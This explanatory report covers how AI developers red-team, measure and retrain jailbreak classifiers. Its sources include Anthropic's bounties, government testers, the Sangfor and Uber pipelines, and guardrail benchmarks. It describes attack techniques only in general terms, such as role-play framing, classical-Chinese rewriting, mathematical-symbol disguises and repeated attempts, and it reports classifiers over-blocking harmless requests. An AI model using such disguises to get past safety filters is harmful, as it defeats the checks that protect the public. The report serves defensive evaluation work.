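In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the other questions. The remaining two entrants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of "universal". Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

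The definition matters less to an attacker than to the organizers. Any of the four methods would have given an attacker those eight answers, though the less general ones would probably take more work to extend to a ninth question.

Participants put in a similar estimated effort to those in the earlier bounty, but this time they broke through the system. One likely reason is that they could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and patch a weakness. Both conditions made the demonstration easier to beat than a live product. The questions and the guarded system also differed from those in the bounty, so comparing the two results does not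 isolate the grader's effect.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that correcting the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the answers of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, because an error in their grades could have changed the number of winners.

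### The automated test of the later version

The later version refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype. In the automated chemical-weapons test, it refused over 95% of held-out attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. No single technique from the test got answers to all ten questions.

The 14% refusal rate in the automated test is easy to confuse with the 14% attack success rate in the replay of red-teamers' prompts. In the automated test, 86% of attempts succeeded against the safety-trained model, because the researchers had kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This selection made the test harder than a random sample of red-teamers' prompts would have been.

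The test was still static because nobody revised the attacks in response to this system's blocks, though the researchers had designed some of them specifically to get around classifiers. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may have raised the score a little.

### Twenty-one findings in four systems

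Anthropic continued the live tests as it redesigned the filters. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by their vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found per attempt. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. This definition partly addresses Willison's objection, because an attack that gets answers to six questions now counts.

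The table gives the raw counts and the resulting rates. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, assuming that findings occur independently and at a constant rate.

| System | Guarded model | Findings | Attempts | Findings per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
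| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the intervals overlap heavily. The final system has the lowest rate, based on a single finding. A second finding would have raised that rate to 10.1 per million, above the rates of the two systems before it. Even if the final system were no better than the oldest, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time.

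Combining the three newer systems gives a firmer result, with 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, or about 8 per million, less than half the rate of the oldest system. If the newer designs were no better, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour between 4% and 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are harder to beat, but it doesn't show how they rank against each other.

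Even this calculation treats the four tests as alike, and they were not:

- For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions.
- It raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and added a bonus for very detailed answers. Participants had less reason to report an attack that answered only six questions.
- It gave participants practice questions with their grading rubrics, which probably made good attacks easier to develop.
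- It stopped charging attempts against a fixed allowance of credits. If people then sent more casual attempts, the rate would fall without any improvement in the filter.

The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this much affected the comparison of the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. They use the discovery rate as their main measure because the amount of red teaming varied widely. The rate corrects for the number of attempts, but not for changes in who was attacking or what they were paid to find.

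Ranking the systems by how long each discovery took gives a different order. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own account. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only one on the final system took 30. These averages include only successful attacks, so they leave out everyone who worked longer and found nothing.

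No bounty participant got all eight questions answered on either of the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues present this in their conference abstract as the main result for the two-stage cascade, after more than 560,000 attempts. However, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade. The main result is therefore accurate about the bounty but overstates how well the cascade resisted skilled attackers.

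### Grading how serious a finding is

Counting jailbreaks gives equal weight to every finding that meets the threshold, although one may expose a routine task and another a dangerous capability. After the report that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Software security already has such a scale for ordinary flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic argues that without an equivalent for jailbreaks, developers cannot agree on what to fix first, or governments on when to step in.

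The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The method works on one narrow target | It works on many kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
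| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

The combined scores place a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, however widely known or easy to use it is.

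Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Reviewers may raise the level set by the total score but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unfixed ones. Adding scores can give a narrow but very dangerous jailbreak the same total as a broad and fairly harmless one, and raising the level can correct this.

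The one-way rule also stops a developer from arguing a score down once the total is known. But scoring the four axes beforehand takes judgment, and a developer that grades its own product has a reason to score them low. A shared scale would be more convincing if outsiders scored the same jailbreaks and reached similar levels.

Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

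### Government and independent testers

In a bounty, the developer chooses the questions, grades the answers and decides what to publish. Outside testers can check that work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* specifies that the figure compares two models released six months apart, on certain kinds of malicious request. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable.

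In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, an AISI researcher attributes the increase to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers around the model, rather than to more capable models. Protection also varies within a single model. AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but other harmful categories did not get the same protection.

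Government testers also find failures for developers to fix. The AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In a test of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

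CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic retrained them in June 2026. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but doesn't give the number of attempts, the hours spent or the failures found, so the verdict can't be compared with the bounty results. Anthropic has since promised US government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and staff to help with the testing.

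British testers have less secure access because AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By mid-October it had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

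Testers outside government can examine models after release. FAR.AI, which has also red-teamed Anthropic's classifiers, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports July results for four leading models tested under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

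Cost is easier to relate to a real attacker than a rate per million attempts, because it suggests who could afford to try. But for the two stronger models, $14,000 is only a lower bound. That amount would deter a casual user, but a well-funded group could spend far more, and the test does not show how much protection would remain against such a group.

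## Retraining on newly found failures

Retraining a classifier on a newly found attack usually stops that attack but may not stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Careless retraining can also make the classifier flag more harmless requests or miss attacks it used to catch.

### The repair cycle

A repair usually takes seven steps:

1. Find the failure. Reports come from bug bounties, customers, internal red teams, published research and reviews of live traffic.
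2. Confirm it. Someone repeats the attack on the current system and checks that the output really breaks the policy.
3. Generate variants. A language model adapts the attack to many other forbidden requests, so that the classifier can't simply memorize one text.
4. Add harmless counterparts that share the attack's style or topic.
5. Retrain the classifier on the new examples together with the old ones.
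6. Test the new version on the new failure, on older attacks and on harmless traffic.
7. Release it, and keep the previous version ready in case something goes wrong.

The result of step 6 depends heavily on whether the test attacks are more copies of the attack in the training data, new variants of it, or a different kind of attack.

### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook (2019) tried this cycle on offensive messages in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would pass. The crowdworkers saw the verdict after each try and had two tries to earn each of five points. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they added nine times as many harmless ones and retrained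 the classifier. They ran three rounds of this. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest version.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. They wrote new messages each time, so the retrained classifiers must have caught more than the texts in their training data. The original classifier flagged 26% of the messages in the first round. The retrained versions flagged 68% in the second round and 81% in the third, while the original would have flagged only 24% and 17%.

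The workers also changed how they wrote. When the researchers asked for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% contained profanity. In the third adversarial round, only 1.2% did, and workers used more negation and figures of speech. On test messages from the three adversarial rounds, a classifier trained on the non-adversarial messages had an F1 of 42, compared with 68 for the one trained on adversarial messages.

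The fixes did much less against a new kind of attack. The researchers next asked workers to continue a conversation, in which a message may be offensive only because of what came before. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own, but not as a reply to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, and the latest classifier, which read only the final message, flagged 22% of their attempts. Training on more single messages could not have solved this, because the classifier had no access to the earlier messages. After training on the new examples, the best version reached an F1 of 66.4 when it could read the whole conversation and 59.0 when it could not.

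Retraining also lowered F1 on the original Wikipedia test, from 83.4 to 78.0 over the three rounds. Precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, with the classifier raising about two and a half times as many false alarms as before. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the drop in F1.

### Making failures harder to find

Redwood Research wanted a filter reliable enough for settings where a single failure would be catastrophic. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a harmless stand-in. Their classifier had to block any story continuation in which a character got injured.

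The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote about 1,700 examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier still failed to catch. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a text and suggested replacements that would lower the text's score. Each new set of attacks replaced an equal number of ordinary training examples, so a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

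Contractors working without the tool took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes. At either rate, one person could still expect to find several failures in the final classifier in an afternoon.

Training the classifier on handwritten attacks and paraphrases already gave it some protection against other methods, since finding failures with the tool took longer. But the contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a hint that a character had died earlier. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics, they still got explicit injuries past it, so the training had covered the contractors' usual tactics better than injuries in general.

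The classifier's performance on ordinary text hardly changed. The researchers tested each version on 100,033 random continuations, 2,447 of which contained injuries. Every version missed two or three of those and wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. That many false alarms would be intolerable in a chatbot, but this system could just generate another continuation. The original classifier already missed so few injuries that this test could not have detected much improvement.

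### Responding to a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through and measured how well a developer could block them after seeing one example of each. They tested six known attack strategies on three chat models, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its inputs. For each strategy, a language model summarized how the example worked and wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests. The researchers fine-tuned the guard on these imitations and on harmless conversations from WildChat, and chose a threshold intended to keep its refusal rate the same.

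Relative to its original level, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same six strategies and by 93.6% on variants that the guard had not seen, such as those with an extra disguise or a different encoding.

When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to block the attacks. The patterns worked well on the familiar versions but much less well on the variants.

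Every variant came from one of the six strategies the guard had already encountered, so the experiment does not show how it would handle a new one. Refusals of harmless WildChat messages rose only slightly, but the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, so the increase might be larger for a product with different traffic.

A developer also has to notice an attack before responding to it. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review would detect successful jailbreaks. They consider rapid response best suited to harms that require a long series of exchanges, because the developer may fix the weakness before the attacker finishes. Rapid response offers little protection when a single answer can do serious damage.

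### Sangfor's six retrainings

The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies has used this kind of cycle in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrained a guardrail classifier with 1.7 billion parameters from version 0, deployed on 30 March, to version 6. Three updates responded to new attack techniques, and three to harmful subjects missing from the training data.

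Sangfor's security team learns of new attack techniques from customers, internal red teaming, research papers and online forums. New subjects are harder to notice because messages about them look ordinary. To find them, software measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples. If at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, a person decides whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. AdaptiveGuard, another system that updates itself, looks for anomalous inputs, but it never adapted to two of the three new subjects because nothing in those messages triggered its detector.

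Once the team confirms a problem, it supplies a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. If the problem is a new attack technique, the models derive rewriting rules from the team's examples and apply them to both harmful and harmless requests. If it is a new subject, the harmless half covers the same subject. The gambling data, for instance, includes both requests for help with gambling and content that discourages it.

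The deployed classifier classifies every example eight times. Sangfor keeps every example the classifier gets wrong at least once or is uncertain about, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a fresh model on the data kept from all rounds. In two rounds, Sangfor also used reinforcement learning to correct remaining mistakes. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

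The table gives F1 scores on messages taken mostly from real traffic and kept out of training.

| Threat, in order of training | Version 0 | Just before training on it | Just after | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
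| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Disguise in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update fixed the problem it targeted and helped much less with others. Training on earlier threats raised the score on a later one by only 3 to 11 points, while training on the threat itself added 11 to 74. The updates helped more with new attacks that used a technique already covered in training. Version 6 scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that use the same techniques as Sangfor's training data but were not in it.

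Training that improves a classifier's performance on known threats can reduce its performance on unknown ones. Reinforcement learning in the role-play round raised the scores on all five threats the classifier had trained on, but it lowered the score on mathematical disguises, which were not yet in the training data, from 73.2 to 68.7.

The harmless counterparts seem to have worked. Version 0 wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play messages, and retraining cut this to under 2%. There was also little sign of forgetting, since version 6 scored slightly higher than version 0 on five of six general safety benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the sixth.

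From April to June, the system fixed 14 of 15 new problems. It failed twice on attacks in a less widely used language, and people took over, because the models that write its training data are weak in such languages. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would miss a harmful request spread over a long conversation.

### Training against an evolving attacker

Sangfor waits for attacks to appear, but a developer can also have software search for them. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, did this at Amazon's cloud division for a guard that checks an AI agent's actions. A policy might allow transfers only up to $500, for example. Each round of training works like this:

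1. An attacker model takes strategies from an archive and uses them to write requests.
2. An agent that has not seen the policy responds by proposing an action, and the guard judges it.
3. Software carries out the action in a simulated environment, even if the guard would have blocked it, and records what happens.
4. A language model labels the action using the policy and this record. A separate program checks the rules, and the researchers discard any case that it cannot decide.
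5. The guard trains on equal numbers of violating and compliant actions, including some saved from earlier rounds.
6. New strategies enter the archive if they pass a test in the training environments.

Running the action matters because an agent does not always do what the request asks. If someone requests a $900 transfer and the agent proposes $400, a label based on the request alone would be wrong. The guard never receives the outcome because in real use it has to decide before the action happens.

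The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter guard for ten rounds and tested it on 1,374 cases from environments not used in training. Every violation involved a tool that the policy permitted, so the guard had to check details such as the amount or the owner of a record. The table also includes a guard trained the same way but with an archive that never changed.

| Guard | Attack success, similar environments | Harmless cases blocked | Attack success, less similar environments | Harmless cases blocked |
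|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Ten rounds, fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Ten rounds, growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on fresh examples, and the growing archive added little. In the similar environments, the guard with the growing archive blocked 15 attacks that the other guard did not, but the other guard had marked 13 of these for verification. When the researchers counted such marks as blocks, the advantage disappeared. The new strategies seem to have made the guard block violations it would otherwise have only marked for verification, without helping it detect many more.

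Over-blocking rose by about four percentage points in both kinds of environment, doubling in one and tripling in the other. In a pilot test of 180 cases with tools simulated by a different system, training cut successful attacks from 20% to 2% but increased over-blocking by 13 points.

All of these tests used fixed sets of attacks, and nobody tried new attacks on the finished guard, so the results can't show whether it had become harder to break. Ziegler and colleagues measured that by timing how long new attacks took.

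### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and soon afterwards a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the hacker had only got the model to continue despite its own refusals, which left the separate classifiers in place. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. If Anthropic is right, there was no classifier failure to fix.

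The next report described how Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, Dario Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

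On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested whether the technique gave attackers anything new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

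Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported behaviour. Officials allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the resulting situation between the company and the administration a "fragile truce".

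Days later, some users complained that the model's performance had declined, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier could explain part of this, because it flags more harmless coding requests, which the system then passes to the weaker Opus 4.8. The complaints alone do not establish the cause.

### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. This figure is the classifier's recall on a single known attack. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the figure covers, how much they varied or how often the previous classifier blocked them.

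The figure does not cover other techniques, and it may not cover reworded versions of this one. Peng and colleagues found that their retrained guard stopped familiar attacks much more reliably than close variants.

Repeated attempts can also get past a classifier with a 99% block rate. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may catch a person who keeps trying. Anthropic adds that the answers that aren't blocked may lack the detail an attacker would need.

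The figure also does not measure how much harm the fix prevented. According to Anthropic, the technique had reached only into the safety margin, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities.

Recall also means little without a false-positive rate, and Anthropic does not give one for the new classifier.

### Forgetting and growing over-blocking

A neural network trained only on new examples can lose abilities it had before, because training changes weights that the network also uses for older cases. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces this loss. Sangfor also trains every version from the original base model, so a bad round doesn't affect the next one. The disadvantage is that the training set keeps growing, which is one reason the company discards many of the easy examples.

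Over-blocking is harder to control because a small increase can seem acceptable in exchange for each fix. If every retraining raises the false-positive rate by 10% of its current value, the rate will be 2.6 times as high after ten rounds. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one may never see an alarming change.

The same thing can happen with missed attacks. Sangfor releases a new version if it reaches an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and scores no more than 5 points below the previous version on any earlier threat. A classifier could therefore lose 4 points on the same threat in each of five rounds, 20 in total, and pass every time. Sangfor's scores did not decline like this, but a fixed minimum score for every earlier threat would rule it out.

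F1 can also hide growing over-blocking, since higher recall can offset lower precision. In the experiment by Dinan and colleagues, separate recall and precision figures showed that the problem was false alarms. A release test should therefore set a limit on false positives in ordinary traffic as well as a minimum score on attacks.

### Release gates at Uber

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before deployment. Uber applies one to every change to the written policies its filter uses, and the same process would suit a retrained classifier.

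Pal and colleagues test each candidate classifier on three datasets: clear cases that it must not get wrong, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. It has to pass on all three. They exclude the examples that prompted the change, near-duplicates of those examples, and other attacks from the same campaign.

A person who did not prepare the change then reviews it. If the reviewer approves it, Uber runs the new version in a shadow deployment on sampled live traffic, and staff judge which version is wrong when it disagrees with the current one. The new version then enforces its decisions in a limited rollout. If performance drops, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous version.

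Retraining on live traffic is also risky because attackers can influence the data. Someone who sends thousands of misleading messages might teach a classifier to ignore a real attack or to block a competitor's customers. Uber limits how many examples it takes from any one source. At Sangfor, a person must confirm every new threat before training begins, which slows the process a little but makes the data harder to poison.

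### Editing the written policy instead

Uber's classifier is a general-purpose language model that reads a list of permitted tasks along with each message, so the company can correct many mistakes by editing the list. Pal and colleagues considered fine-tuning a classifier, but the fine-tuned version did worse on agents missing from its training data and needed retraining when an agent's tasks changed.

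The model first received only a general description of each agent, then a list of permitted tasks, and then a version of that list revised after a review of the model's mistakes.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 85.7% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted tasks | 93.2% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Revised list | 95.9% | 93.5% | 3.6% |

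The revision caught more out-of-scope messages without blocking more harmless ones, which retraining often fails to do. But the mistakes came from the same benchmark used to measure the result, so the improvement may be smaller on new messages. Uber reports that in production the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

Editing the policy works when the classifier interprets a message correctly but the policy is vague or incomplete. If a customer asks about a new service that nobody has added to the list, one more line may solve the problem, and staff can read the change before it takes effect. Clearer wording helps much less when the classifier can't recognize a disguised request, as with the mathematical symbols that got past Sangfor's earlier versions. In that case the developer needs new training examples or a more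 capable classifier.

Some repairs need both steps, as with Fable 5's biology classifier, which Anthropic retrained on data generated from a rewritten policy.

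## Comparing the filters with existing moderation and guardrail products

A company that does not want to build, red-team and retrain its own filter can choose from dozens of existing ones. Vendors publish scores for many of them, but the scores rarely come from the same test.

### Kinds of product

| Kind | Examples | Policy | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free moderation endpoint | OpenAI's omni-moderation | Fixed categories | OpenAI |
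| Cloud service | Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Built-in checks, sometimes with the customer's own forbidden topics | The cloud company |
| Open-weight guard | Llama Guard, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, Shieldstral | Fixed categories, or a policy supplied with each request | The customer |
| Commercial filter | Lakera Guard, Gray Swan's Cygnal | Mostly the vendor's | The vendor |
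| General model prompted as a judge | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gpt-oss-120b | Whatever the prompt contains | The model's developer, or the customer if the weights are open |

An open-weight guard stays the same until the customer replaces it, while a vendor can change a hosted filter at any time. Cloud services tend to bundle several checks. Amazon's service combines content filters with forbidden topics, removal of personal data and detection of prompt attacks, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of 17 such products. In November 2026 the directory still listed its own lab tests of the Amazon and Azure services as pending, so it can be used to compare their features but not their accuracy.

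In 2026 several companies also began selling decision models, which they advertise as fast and inexpensive classifiers. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) names TypeSafe's Jev as the first and lists later ones from Perplexity, Cloudflare and OpenAI. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, October 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat, which published the comparison, has an interest in how its own guardrails perform.

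### Specialized guards and general models on plain requests

The broadest independent comparison, *BELLS-O* (2026), covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom sells a guardrail product, carried it out with the French research centre CeSIA and a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute.

To test how well 24 of the systems screen requests, the researchers assembled 1,400 prompts, 1,100 harmful (100 in each of 11 categories) and 300 harmless. The harmful prompts came from the researchers themselves, existing datasets and a language model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt, and they left out borderline cases. Each guard received its usual input format, while every general model received the same short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The table gives averages over five repetitions for some of the systems,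 with the time and cost of checking one prompt at a time.

| System | Kind | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Open-weight guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Open-weight guard | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
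| Ministral 3B | General model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial filter | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open-weight guard | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | $0.08 |
| omni-moderation | Free endpoint | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 74.0% | 0.0% | Not timed | Not timed |
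| Llama Guard 4 12B | Open-weight guard | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Open-weight guard | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The best guards and the best general models caught about the same share of violations. Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b was not statistically significant. On a separate set of 1,300 prompts with responses, five systems, including both guards and general models, scored within 1.8 percentage points of each other. Ministral 3B caught the largest share of harmful responses (96.1%) but also flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of the harmful responses and flagged no harmless ones.

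The median specialized guard took about a fifth as long as the median general model. Part of that gap is network delay, because many guards ran on local hardware while the general models were accessed over the internet. Among systems accessed over the internet, the guards were still about three times as fast.

Neither guard models nor general models were consistently cheaper. Checking 1,000 prompts one by one cost about twice as much with Qwen3Guard as with gpt-oss-120b, because the guard used a whole GPU for each prompt. Checking many prompts at once cut the guard's cost to $0.004 per 1,000. A busy product can therefore run its own guard very cheaply, but one with little traffic may pay less for a general model.

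The uniform instruction disadvantaged some general models. When Waibl and colleagues tried two longer instructions in separate runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5% with either, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with one and 89.8% with the other. Using the same instruction for every model avoids favouring a developer, but the scores then depend partly on how well that instruction suits each model.

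### Disguised requests and injected instructions

The result changes when attackers disguise their requests. Waibl and colleagues tested five dedicated attack detectors and 14 general models on about 19,000 prompts from four jailbreak collections. Some prompts applied a jailbreak technique to a harmless question, and the researchers labelled these harmless.

| System | Kind | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
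|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Attack detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| PIGuard | Attack detector | 72.7% | 58.5% |

All five detectors flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the detectors detect the form of an attack rather than the harm in the request. Training on harmless prompts written in the style of attacks is meant to prevent this.

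An operator who wants to know about every attempted jailbreak would count many of Lakera Guard's flags on this material as correct, but the flags would be nearly useless to an operator who only wants to stop harmful requests. The exact rates are less certain than the number of prompts suggests, because all the harmless prompts in one collection are variations on a single sentence.

In this role, the median general model took up to 37 times as long as the median detector, and the most advanced commercial models cost 10 to 100 times as much. Paying for a newer or larger model mainly reduced false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts and its predecessor 25.6%, but both caught about 77% of the jailbreaks. For one family of disguises, 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the prompts.

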